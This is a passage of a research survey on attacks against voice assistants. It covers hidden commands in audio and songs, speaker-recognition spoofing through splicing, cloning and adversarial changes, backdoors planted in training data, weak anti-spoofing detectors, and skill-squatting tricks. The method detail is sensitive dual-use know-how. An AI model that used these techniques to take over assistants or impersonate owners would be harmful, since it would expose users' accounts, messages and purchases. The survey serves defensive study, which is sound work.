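Suppose a recording has two frames and the target is the single letter "a". The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" all count as "a". If each frame gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and the blank 0.3, their probabilities sum to 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.07 and the loss is 2.66. If the attacker's change raises the probability of "a" to 0.6 in both frames and leaves the blank at 0.3, the sum rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.33.

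A white-box attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio would affect the loss. She adjusts every sample slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then recalculates and repeats, often thousands of times. Carlini and Wagner found that a single larger step was not enough for a targeted attack, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. The same kind of calculation also works against speaker recognition, with an identity as the target.

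Carlini and Wagner chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 speech recordings and altered the recordings to produce them. All 1,000 attempts produced an exact match. The average change was 31 dB quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. The loudest changes were near −15 dB, or 18%. Changes to classical music had to be louder, averaging −20 dB. Making speech disappear from the transcript was easier, with changes quieter than −45 dB.

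These results apply only to audio files. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker, and even faint random noise restored a harmless transcript. When Carlini and Wagner included simulated noise in the calculation, the examples still worked with noise added, but the change to the audio had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

Carlini and Wagner likened the average change to the background noise of a quiet room while someone is talking, but they did not run a listening test. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues considered the changes in such earlier attacks easy for people to identify. Their own method uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time inaudible. By placing the change where the recording masks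 it, they kept a 100% success rate for full sentences, and a study with listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had applied a similar model of hearing to a different type of recogniser. Neither attack was tested in a real room. The 2018 work used audio files, and Qin and colleagues tested robustness with simulated distortions.

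### Commands hidden in songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) aimed to make adversarial examples that work through a loudspeaker. They started with songs because people play them willingly and a radio station or video site can deliver the same song to many devices at once.

Their target was Kaldi, in which the acoustic model assigns each frame to one of several thousand units of sound. The team first had Kaldi process a plain spoken command and noted the sequence of units, b. They then looked for a change to the song that would make its own sequence, g, match:

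minimise ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁, subject to |δ| ≤ l,

where l limits the change to any one sample. They also shortened the command. According to Yuan and colleagues, people need six or more frames to recognise a speech sound, while most recognisers need only three or four, so a shorter command is harder for people to hear. For the over-the-air version, they added random noise to the song during the calculation, so that the result would tolerate the distortions of different loudspeakers and microphones.

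With file input, Kaldi transcribed every word of all 12 commands correctly. The change to the song had at most 4% of the song's power. Over the air, the researchers played two commands through loudspeakers, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 m away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. It transcribed between 60% and 96% of the words correctly, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. These are word-level figures, so they probably overstate how often Kaldi would transcribe a whole command correctly.

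The over-the-air songs also contained much larger changes. Yuan and colleagues describe them as slightly bigger, but the ratios they report, 1.3 to 1.7 dB, mean the added signal had about 70% as much power as the song. In a survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% found something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music. For the over-the-air versions, the average was 65%. Many of these listeners blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio. Nobody identified a word of the hidden commands in either version, so the attack concealed the commands even when listeners noticed something wrong with the sound.

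### Attacks on commercial assistants

The recognisers behind Alexa and Google Assistant, unlike Kaldi and DeepSpeech, are closed to inspection, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, trained a small model to imitate them. They generated the target commands in 14 synthetic voices and varied the speed and background noise. They then sent the recordings to a company's online transcription service and trained the model on the transcripts it returned. This took about 1,500 queries per service, or 4.6 hours of audio.

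The small model imitated the service only roughly, so the team paired it with a larger open-source Kaldi model unrelated to the target. They refined each adversarial song on the two models in turn and tried the results on the service. As they refined a song for the command "clear notification", Amazon's transcript changed from "I don't" to "notification" and then to the full command.

The table shows the number of commands, out of ten, for which the team found at least one working example. The last column covers examples made without the imitation model.

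| Company | File sent to the online service | Over the air | Over the air, without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | Assistant 10, Home 9 | Assistant 4, Home 4 |
| Microsoft | 10 | Cortana 10 | Cortana 2 |
| Amazon | 4 | Echo 10 | Echo 0 |
| IBM | 10 | 10 (re-recorded, no device) | 3 |

Amazon's file score was low partly because the service also failed to recognise some of the plain synthetic commands. Over the air, the main attack worked for 49 of the 50 commands (98%), but the criterion was generous, since an example had to work only at least twice in up to 30 plays. For 38 of the 50 commands, the attack worked on more than a third of the plays. The greatest distances reported were 2 m for an Echo and 50 cm for Cortana. No participant in the listening study identified a command after hearing a song once.

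To check whether the devices were simply hearing quiet speech under the music, the team mixed an ordinary synthetic voice into the same songs, at the same loudness relative to the music as their calculated changes. The calculation mattered for seven of the eight commands, where the plain mixture failed in all ten plays and the calculated version worked between three and nine times. For the eighth, "take a picture", the plain mixture worked nine times and the calculated version five.

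These successes can be short-lived. Songs made for other assistants also controlled Apple's Siri in January 2019, but by July they no longer did.

An attacker on a video call can play a command through the victim's computer loudspeaker to a voice assistant in the same room. This route is harder because conferencing software compresses speech, suppresses noise and loses some of the data. In *When Evil Calls* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues sent ten examples of each of several earlier attacks through Zoom. CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper failed every time, and the garbled speech of Abdullah and colleagues worked once. The team's own attack, which accounts for the call's effects when computing the audio, reached all ten targets with about 1,500 queries. The comparison favours the new attack, since the earlier ones were not designed for this channel.

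In time-scale modification, the attacker speeds up or slows down short segments of a recording, without adding any sound, until the recogniser makes a mistake. The attacker finds the right speeds by trial and error, using only the transcripts. Changing the speed of one segment spoiled a DeepSpeech transcript within 50 queries. A targeted attack needs a starting sentence that already sounds a little like the command. For example, "an old pen of the doctor" became "open the door". Played over the air, a phrase modified this way woke an Amazon Echo from more than 7 m away. The language model can contribute to the error by replacing a correct result from the acoustic model with a more familiar phrase.

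### Whether one example fools several recognisers

An attacker who cannot inspect or query a recogniser has to make the example on another model and hope that it also fools the target. Researchers disagree about how often examples transfer in this way.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in *SoK* that adversarial examples almost never transfer between models. They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random numbers used at the start. They then made 17,243 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's method. None produced its target phrase on another copy, even among the ten most likely transcripts. Examples also failed to transfer between copies that started from the same random numbers, which the team attributes to small unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out the training. None of the 239,968 examples made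 with a second method transferred either.

Some examples did transfer when the attackers chose a much easier target. When they aimed for the transcript that the recogniser already ranked second most likely, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer design.

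Chen and colleagues, whose 2021 survey shares several authors with CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper, reached the opposite conclusion. They also began with Carlini and Wagner's method and DeepSpeech, but trained their examples to withstand noise. Five of their ten phrases transferred to Microsoft's commercial service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 examples worked on that service, but none worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech. Similarity between models therefore cannot fully explain why examples transfer.

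Part of the disagreement comes from how Chen and colleagues counted successes. They counted a phrase if it appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts, or DeepSpeech's ten, and they ignored an extra word at the start. An assistant normally acts on a single transcript, so some of these successes might not have triggered anything. The 92 examples were also not independent, because the team saved a new version of the same altered song clip after every ten steps of the calculation. The result is better evidence that a phrase can transfer than that it will do so 95% of the time.

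Looser counting does not explain everything, since Abdullah and colleagues also checked the ten most likely transcripts and found nothing. Robustness is probably the more important difference. A standard adversarial example makes the smallest change that works, so it only just crosses the boundary between two transcripts in one model. The boundary lies elsewhere in another model, so the example fails to cross it. An example that has to survive noise needs a stronger and less specific change. Chen and colleagues also noticed that their examples were closer to normal speech when the hidden words had roughly their normal length, and suggest that this affects transfer.

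Attacks can transfer to commercial systems, but an attacker cannot count on it. In Devil's Whisper, examples made without a model that imitates the target worked over the air for 13 of 50 commands. Where the target was a device, an example counted as working only if the device carried out the command. The changes that transfer also tend to be louder, which makes them easier to notice. The more they resemble real speech, the less clear it is that the recogniser is making an error.

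Attackers can avoid the problem by querying the target directly. Early attacks of this kind needed hundreds of thousands of queries, which is slow and expensive on a paid service. *Decoding Deception* (2025) explores cheaper versions, including one that estimates the direction of each adjustment from the model's outputs. It also covers poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a recogniser's training data. The resulting error still appears in the transcript, but the attacker caused it before the device was switched on.

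Most success rates for these attacks are several years old. Companies have since replaced or retrained many of the recognisers, and OpenAI's Whisper and later models differ from DeepSpeech and Kaldi in design and training. The earlier figures are therefore poor predictors of how well an attack would work on newer recognisers.

### Protecting the recogniser

Standard adversarial examples are fragile, so the simplest defence is to disturb every recording slightly before recognition. Yuan and colleagues proposed adding noise or reducing the sampling rate, and both worked against CommanderSong in preliminary tests. However, an attacker who expects the disturbance can account for it when computing the example, as Carlini and Wagner did with noise, and produce a louder attack that still works.

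Other defences remove information that people do not need. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) filtered out the parts of the signal that change fastest and trained the recogniser on what was left. Their final model was more than four times as robust to targeted attacks and performed about as well as the original on normal speech.

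Żelasko and colleagues passed recordings through a vocoder, a program that regenerates speech from its features and so tends to remove the attacker's change. They also tested an attacker who knew about the vocoder and accounted for it when computing the change. The recogniser still got most of the attacker's target phrase wrong, which is better evidence that the defence works than a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the vocoder.

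Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, is a common defence in image recognition. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues doubt that it suits speech recognition. It can reduce accuracy for ordinary users, and it cannot help against garbled commands whose features match those of normal speech, because the model has no way to tell the two apart.

A defence against garbled commands has to act before the software discards what distinguishes them from normal speech. Checking whether a recording contains speech is not enough. When the 2019 team ran a standard speech detector on 36 of their garbled files, it detected speech in all of them. The team also doubts that removing fixed feature extraction would help, because their attack worked on DeepSpeech, which they describe as learning its own features. However, Carlini and Wagner describe a version of DeepSpeech that starts with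 a fixed mel-scale step, so the attack's success does not settle whether removing fixed extraction would help. It is more promising to check for very low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and most human voices do not.

If adversarial examples rarely transfer between recognisers, a second recogniser should usually transcribe one differently from the first. Chen and colleagues describe defences that compare transcripts from several models, or from several versions of the same recording, and treat a mismatch as a warning. These defences are less likely to work against examples built to transfer, or against garbled speech, which fooled recognisers of many designs.

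To resist attacks that use nonsense words, a recogniser must be able to detect when its input contains no real words. Google Assistant did this for some of Bispham and colleagues' inputs, replying that it did not understand. A stricter threshold would block more such inputs but would probably also reject more genuine commands from people who speak unclearly or with an unfamiliar accent.

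## Audio to identity: attacks on speaker recognition

An attack on speaker recognition makes the assistant attribute a command to someone who is not speaking to it. The transcript can still be correct, and the attacker usually needs it to be, because she wants the assistant to carry out a particular command with the owner's privileges.

### What a recognised voice unlocks

Assistants use voice identity mainly to decide whose information to give out. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendars, reminders, music and tailored replies from skills. A household can restrict voice shopping to recognised members, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books. Google Assistant compares each speaker with stored voice models and, according to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice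 Match*, treats anyone it cannot match as a guest, who gets no personal results. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes similar uses for Gemini for Home. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, the speaker can recognise up to six voices and give those users access to messages, calendars, phone calls and secure accessories.

The companies do not present speaker recognition as strong security. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) points out that Alexa does not claim to authenticate people by voice. In 2024, Google warned users that somebody with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view a calendar. GearBrain's *Apple HomePod* quotes Apple as admitting that Siri may have trouble telling apart children or people with similar voices. If Siri is unsure who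 is speaking, it asks for the speaker's name, and so relies on what the person says rather than on their voice.

Alexa reports its confidence in a speaker's identity to skills as a number, which can reach at most 300 from the voice alone. For riskier actions, a skill can request level 400, which also requires the user to say a PIN, as Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* explains.

### From a voice to a score

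The likelihood ratio described earlier belongs to an older generation of systems. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), developers of current systems train a neural network on recordings of many speakers to turn any recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people. In one common design, which Ji describes in his slides, the network analyses frames of 20 to 30 milliseconds and then takes the mean and standard deviation of the results over the whole recording, so long and short sentences give lists of the same length.

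The owner then enrols by saying a few phrases, and the system stores the resulting embedding as a reference. Alexa also updates its model of a user's voice over time, according to Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*.

When somebody speaks later, the system computes a new embedding, b, and compares it with the reference, a. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

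Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the owner's reference was (3, 4). A new recording with the embedding (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Verification compares this similarity with a threshold, and identification picks the enrolled voice with the highest similarity. A household assistant also needs an "unknown" answer, or it would identify every visitor as a family member.

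### Setting the threshold

A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts the wrong person, and a false rejection when it turns away the right one. Take an invented example in which an assistant scores ten commands from the owner and ten from other people:

- Owner: 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80, 0.85
- Others: 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.27, 0.30, 0.36, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
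|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.54 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Raising the threshold keeps more strangers out but also rejects the owner more often. At a threshold of 0.54, the system accepts 20% of strangers' attempts and rejects 20% of the owner's. This shared rate is called the equal error rate, and researchers use it to compare systems without having to agree on a threshold. A perfect system has an equal error rate of 0%, and one that guesses at random has 50%.

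A real product can use any threshold. A bank might choose a high one and accept that it will reject some customers. He and colleagues note that voice assistants do not require a strict match, partly because people talk to them from across noisy rooms.

False acceptance rates normally describe strangers who speak in their own voices, so they are of little use for estimating the risk of spoofing, in which an attacker presents replayed, synthetic, converted or imitated speech as a particular person's live voice. In the example, a cloned voice that scored 0.68 would pass at all three thresholds. The assistant would need a threshold of at least 0.69 to reject it, which would also reject five of the owner's ten commands.

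### How the wake phrase affects the score

How much the owner's scores overlap with other people's depends partly on the words spoken. This matters most for assistants that check identity only on the wake phrase. *On the Influence of Text Content on Pass-Phrase Strength* (Valenti, Daniel and Evans) compares spoken pass-phrases to text passwords, some of which are more secure than others.

He, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *"OK, Siri" or "Hey, Google"*, measured how the content of speech affects false recognition, using recordings of 2,457 speakers. They cut the recordings into phones, the individual sounds of speech, and reassembled these into 14.6 million test samples, so that they could change the content while keeping the speaker, the recognition model and the recording conditions the same. They then related the rate of false recognition to the number, variety and order of the phones, and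 to which phones were used.

According to Ji's slides, voices became easier to tell apart as a phrase grew to about ten phones; beyond that, extra length helped less. Repeating a word helped only in phrases of fewer than five phones. Vowels generally distinguished speakers better than consonants did, and the order of the phones made no difference. "Hey Google" is therefore a safer wake phrase than "Google" alone.

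The team combined these effects into the PROLE score and used it to rate 30 wake phrases from 19 products. USSLAB's *Voiceprint security* explains that the score runs from 0 to 10, with higher values for phrases that separate speakers better. A manufacturer can calculate it from the text alone, and so compare phrases before recording anybody. However, the samples were spliced together from separate sounds, and natural speech may behave somewhat differently. A distinctive phrase also does not protect against a recording of the owner saying it.

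### Replay and imitation

A replay attack requires a recording of the owner saying either the whole command or pieces that the attacker can join together. The system gives the recording a high score because the voice is the owner's. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented replay attack to the 1990s, when researchers found that a recording could get past early verification systems. Some systems accept only a fixed phrase, which makes a random recording useless. A wake phrase offers less protection, because everybody knows it and the owner says it aloud every day.

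A human imitator with a good ear and a suitable voice can attack speaker recognition without recordings or software. The score rises if she reproduces the pitch and tone that the embedding captures. Ji lists imitation as an attack, but also tells students that a person's voiceprint stays the same however convincingly they mimic somebody else. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless imitators succeed only when their own voices are already close to the target's. Success depends on individual talent, so researchers have found it difficult to test imitation on a large scale. Kamel and colleagues also mention that speaking through a plastic pipe, a cruder method, can defeat voice recognition or the checks for a live speaker.

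### Commands assembled from unrelated speech

An attacker who has recordings of the owner, but not of the words needed for a command, can build those words from smaller pieces of speech. A 2024 study by He, Kundu and Ahamad tested this on Alexa. They cut ordinary speech into diphones, each of which runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, and joined these into commands such as "ask Chevrolet to unlock my car". The result sounded unnatural, but the speaker-recognition score can still be high because every piece comes from the owner's voice.

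The researchers tried nine commands in each of 20 voices. Alexa recognised the right intent in 169 of the 180 tests. It reported the highest confidence, 300, that the enrolled user was speaking for 19 of the 20 voices, and 200 for the other. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 90%, not 95%.) Much more natural synthetic voices, made with a neural network, did only slightly better, with 300 for all 20.

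With less speech from the target, some diphones were missing, so the researchers took them from another person of the same sex. They report that half of the commands succeeded with 30 seconds of the target's speech and 80% with four minutes.

These figures reflect Alexa's tolerance as much as the quality of the imitation. The researchers also played commands in one person's voice to an Alexa enrolled with another person of the same sex. In 53 of 180 such pairings, Alexa reported a confidence of 200 or more that the wrong person was the enrolled user. The voices used to fill the gaps were the ones that scored best in this test, so they would sometimes have passed without any speech from the target.

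The set-up also differed from a real attack in two ways. The researchers fed the audio to Alexa digitally, so it never crossed a room. To avoid using real people's biometric data, they enrolled each user with a synthetic version of the voice. It is unclear whether a profile made from the real voice would be easier or harder for the attack to match.

### Cloned and converted voices

Newer cloning systems generate speech instead of joining recorded pieces. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes how a text-to-speech system takes a written sentence and an embedding of the target speaker, and produces the sentence in that speaker's voice. Clones score well partly because the embedding summarizes the same qualities that the verification system measures, and developers train the cloning system to reproduce them.

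Voice conversion starts from another person's speech instead of text, and changes the voice to the target's while keeping the words. The attacker can speak the command herself, and Kamel and colleagues report that current tools can work in real time, so she could also hold a live conversation. Text-to-speech and voice conversion both now have versions that can copy a voice absent from their training data, so an attacker may need only a short sample.

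In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used three freely available systems to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers from 20 minutes of speech each. They tested the clones on ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verification model, with a threshold strict enough that the model accepted only 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

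| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text to speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text to speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone scored within the real speaker's normal range. Hong and colleagues conclude that clones can easily get past commercial systems. However, they trained the model themselves on a public speech dataset, so their percentages do not measure how often Alexa or Siri would accept a clone.

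Attackers also need less speech than before. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) covers clones made from different amounts of reference speech, some from a single sentence. All scored above 0.70 on another verification model, ERes2NetV2, which suggests that one sentence can be enough for a close match. However, scores from different models are not directly comparable, and without an acceptance threshold, 0.70 does not show that a system would have accepted the clones.

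The best-known frauds with cloned voices are weaker evidence about assistants. In 2019, criminals imitated a German chief executive on the phone and persuaded an employee of a British energy company to send €220,000, but no speaker recognition software was involved.

### Adversarial examples aimed at the speaker score

An attacker can also start with any voice and calculate a small change that raises its speaker score. The method and the access required are the same as for attacks on speech recognition, except that the attacker measures progress by this score. The change only has to move the embedding towards the owner's reference, so the voice need not sound like the owner's to a human listener.

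*Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the first successful attack of this type to 2018. The attackers altered each recording in a single step, in the direction that most affected the model's output. With full knowledge of the model, they raised its false acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%. When they prepared the altered recordings on a different model, the target's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 46%.

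Carlini and Wagner had found that a single step was not enough to produce a chosen transcript. The difference is plausible, because an attacker on a verification system only needs to push one number past a threshold, while a transcript has to be right letter by letter. The speaker verification examples also seem to transfer between models more readily than the speech recognition examples described earlier, although the 46% comes from one early study that used only audio files.

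Attackers face further obstacles outside the laboratory. Ji notes that a black-box system may not return its scores, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change has brought her closer to the threshold. It is also harder to make one voice pass for another when the speakers are of different sexes. Lan and colleagues consider attacks over a telephone line even harder than those over the air, because the network also compresses the signal.

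### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor attack starts while the speaker model is being trained, before the product exists, so the attacker needs a way to influence the training data or process. She adds recordings that contain a trigger, such as a particular sound, and labels them so that the model learns to connect the trigger with a chosen result. The finished model behaves normally until somebody plays the trigger, which raises the score whatever the voice sounds like.

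In speaker verification, owners enrol after training, so the attacker generally cannot train the model to link the trigger to a specific owner's name. She has to make the trigger produce embeddings that will match people who were not in the training data.

Kamel and colleagues warn that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data, one malicious participant can corrupt the model for everyone. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024) covers backdoor attacks on both speech and speaker recognition and cites work on triggers such as ultrasound. There is less evidence on these attacks than on cloning. Kamel and colleagues describe audio model poisoning as underexplored, with no standard tests for comparing attacks.

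Under the working rule, a backdoor belongs to the stage where the error appears, as with a poisoned speech recogniser, although a defender would need to find the corrupted training data.

### Anti-spoofing classifiers

Speaker verification checks whose voice a recording resembles. An anti-spoofing classifier is a separate model that estimates whether the speech is genuine or fake, and developers train it on labelled examples of both. It has its own threshold and equal error rate. He, Kundu and Ahamad wrote in 2024 that voice assistants did not yet use liveness detection to screen out synthetic commands.

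These classifiers do very well on fakes from the systems they trained on. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on such fakes, but the rate rose to 24.84% on speech they collected from eight newer systems. At that rate, the detector accepts about one fake in four and rejects about one genuine recording in four, so an owner who gives 20 commands a day would have about five refused. The new test set had only 326 clips, but other work has found the same pattern.

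*HoliAntiSpoof* (2026) compares an audio-language model, trained to analyse fake speech, with conventional detectors. One of these is AASIST, a neural network that Hong and colleagues also used in their detector. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without further training, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesis and conversion systems. The table gives equal error rates.

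| Source | Detector | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | AASIST with a pretrained speech model | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| *HoliAntiSpoof* | AASIST | 2.65% | 7.41% and 16.80% |
| *HoliAntiSpoof* | Audio-language model | 1.11% | 0.39% and 8.52% |
| Sharma and Wang | Best of eight detectors | Not tested | 28.98% |

The audio-language model did better than AASIST on both unfamiliar collections, and on one of them it made hardly any errors. Its results on the two differ by a factor of more than 20, so a good score on one new collection is little guarantee of a good score on another. Sharma and Wang report the most discouraging results, with four of their eight detectors having error rates between 47% and 58%, no better than guessing. Recordings from one voice conversion system, Seed-VC, were the hardest to detect, and every detector had an error rate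 of at least 41% on them. Sharma and Wang suggest that Seed-VC's output preserves many features of genuine speech.

Everyday changes to a recording also affect detection. MP3 compression raised the error rate of Sharma and Wang's best detector from 26.7% to 48.4%, while added white noise lowered it to 17.4%. However, the researchers added noise only to the fake recordings, so the detector may have been picking out the noise rather than the fakery. In Hong and colleagues' test, noise raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy examples brought it back down to 2.55%.

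Training on more fakes does not necessarily help a detector catch unfamiliar ones. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) reports that detectors usually did best on new data when trained on only 20% of the available examples. Further examples from the same synthesis methods made them worse, probably because they overfitted to the quirks of those methods. Adding more methods helped more than adding more recordings. Even a varied collection goes out of date. Hong and colleagues point out that new synthesis systems appear every month, while retraining a detector can take much longer.

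An anti-spoofing classifier is also a model that an attacker can target directly. In what Kamel and colleagues call adversarial spoofing, the attacker clones the owner's voice and then adds a small calculated change to the audio, designed to get it past both the verification system and the anti-spoofing classifier.

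## Text to intent: attacks on language understanding and skill selection

An attack on the text-to-intent stage leaves the transcript correct but causes the assistant to choose the wrong intent or skill. In most known attacks of this kind, the attacker publishes a skill and waits for users to open it by mistake. The attacker doesn't need a recording of anyone's voice or a loudspeaker near the device.

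### How an assistant chooses an intent and a skill

In *Life after Speech Recognition*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how outside developers contribute to language understanding on Alexa and Google Assistant. Each developer registers the name that opens the skill and supplies sample sentences for each intent, or thing the skill can do. A banking skill might list "what is my balance" under one intent and "transfer money to Alice" under another. The developer marks "Alice" as a slot for first names, so the software also accepts "Bob" and passes the name on with the intent.

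The platform combines the samples from all developers with those for its own functions. An intent classifier compares each new transcript with this collection, gives every plausible intent a confidence score and selects the one with the highest score. Users often name the skill they want, but the assistant can also pick one based on the content of a request. According to *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020), the assistant tries the company's built-in functions first and turns to third-party skills if none fits.

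People rarely repeat a sample sentence word for word, so the matching has to be flexible. A request for "True Banks" should still open a skill called True Bank. In 2019, Google Assistant always allowed such variations, while Alexa allowed them only after the user had installed the skill. Developers can limit this flexibility. Bispham and colleagues describe an optional fallback on Alexa that rejects sentences with low confidence scores. Without it, an open skill matches anything the user says to one of its functions. A stricter limit rejects more sentences that mean something else, but it also rejects more valid requests that are phrased unusually.

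Since April 2017, Alexa users have been able to open a skill without first enabling it. If Alexa selects the wrong skill, it can therefore start one the user has never heard of.

### How a longer name wins

In *Dangerous Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019) found that Alexa and Google Assistant both looked for the longest skill name that matched the command. Suppose the catalogue contains a popular skill called "sleep sounds" and an attacker's skill called "sleep sounds please". If a user says "open sleep sounds please", the assistant transcribes the command correctly but opens the attacker's skill, because that name matches all three words after "open" and the popular skill's name matches only two. If the user leaves out "please", the popular skill opens.

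Choosing the skill with the longest matching name is sensible when developers are honest, because somebody who asks for "funny cat facts" probably doesn't want the skill called "cat facts". The rule fails when the extra word is only a courtesy, such as "please", because a dishonest developer can register a skill name that includes it.

The team surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to find out how often people add such words. When shown a list of phrasings, 64% of the Amazon users and 55% of the Google users said they had opened a skill with "please". A list can prompt people to tick too many boxes, so the team also asked for examples in the users' own words. Among those who answered, half of the Amazon users and 41% of the Google users included "please" at least once.

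The researchers then chose ten skills on each platform and registered a rival to each, with one extra word in the name. The table shows how many of the ten rivals opened when a synthetic voice spoke the longer phrase.

| Added word | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "please" | 10 | 0 |
| "my" | 7 | 0 |
| "the" | 10 | 0 |
| "app" | 10 | 10 |

Google filtered out names containing certain suspicious words but checked only their spelling. When the team misspelled "please" and "my" in the rivals' names, all the rivals opened.

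Zhang, Mi and colleagues also published four harmless Alexa skills with names similar to that of a popular skill, which users opened by saying "sleep sounds". A fifth skill, with a name unlike any other, served as a control. The table shows how much the public used the skills over three weeks.

| Name that opens the skill | Users | Requests the skill could not handle, per user | Sessions ended without playing a sound, per user |
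|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

More than a fifth of the requests the imitation skills could not handle were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. This and the high rate of abandoned sessions are good evidence that some users had opened the wrong skill. This evidence doesn't show how many, since a person who asks for "sleep sounds" may be content with any skill that plays them.

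### Names that sound alike

In skill squatting, the attacker chooses a skill name that the assistant tends to confuse with a legitimate one. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, looked for words that Alexa predictably gets wrong. They took 11,460 recordings of 188 single words, spoken by 60 people from six regions of the United States, and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% correctly.

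Most errors varied too much to help an attacker. Alexa misheard "unadvised", for example, in 147 different ways. But for 24 of the words (12.8%), Alexa was wrong more than half the time and gave the same wrong answer in more than half of those cases. Eight of the 24 were homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". Ten differed from the wrong answer by one speech sound, as "coal" does from "call". Two were compound words that Alexa split. Of the remaining four, one was a common misspelling, and the team could not explain the other three.

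The team then tested whether these errors would open the wrong skill. They used half the speakers to find predictable errors, built a pair of skills for each of the 27 words this produced, and played requests spoken by the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs and more than half the time for 18. It opened every time for "coal", "lung" and "sell". One of the two pairs the attack never worked on was "loud" and "louder", because "louder" is a built-in command and Alexa raised the volume instead.

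An attacker can also choose words that Alexa misrecognises mainly for one group of people. "Rip" opened a skill called "Rap" in 97.9% of requests from women but 66.7% of requests overall. Ten of the 12 words chosen by gender and eight of the 11 chosen by region had a significantly different success rate in the target group. The groups were small, with only ten speakers from each region.

Single words are hard to recognise because they give the language model no context. Zhang, Mi and colleagues, who call their version of the attack voice squatting, instead tested the full names of 100 real skills from each platform. They played recordings of 20 fluent English speakers to the devices from one foot (30 cm) away in a quiet room. For an average speaker, Alexa misrecognised 45 of the 100 names and Google Assistant six.

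The team also used synthetic voices to find skill names that the assistants got wrong every time, and registered the wrong versions as new skills in a test environment. With Amazon's synthetic voice, a request for the real skill opened the imitation for ten of 17 names on Alexa and four of seven on Google Assistant. For example, a request for "Florida snake quiz" opened "Florida state quiz".

Similar skill names also cause errors without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found a review of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, from a user who kept getting facts about fish. They found no clear evidence that developers had deliberately chosen confusable names in Amazon's store.

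### Where sound-alike names belong

Ji places sound-alike names under intent, although the working rule would place them under the transcript. He describes the technique as using homophones, but his English examples, "wet"/"what" and "lung"/"lang", are not homophones. Each pair in Kumar and colleagues' list differs by one speech sound.

These examples, like "rat game" earlier, support placing the attack in the audio-to-text stage, because a more accurate recogniser would stop it without any change to the catalogue of skills.

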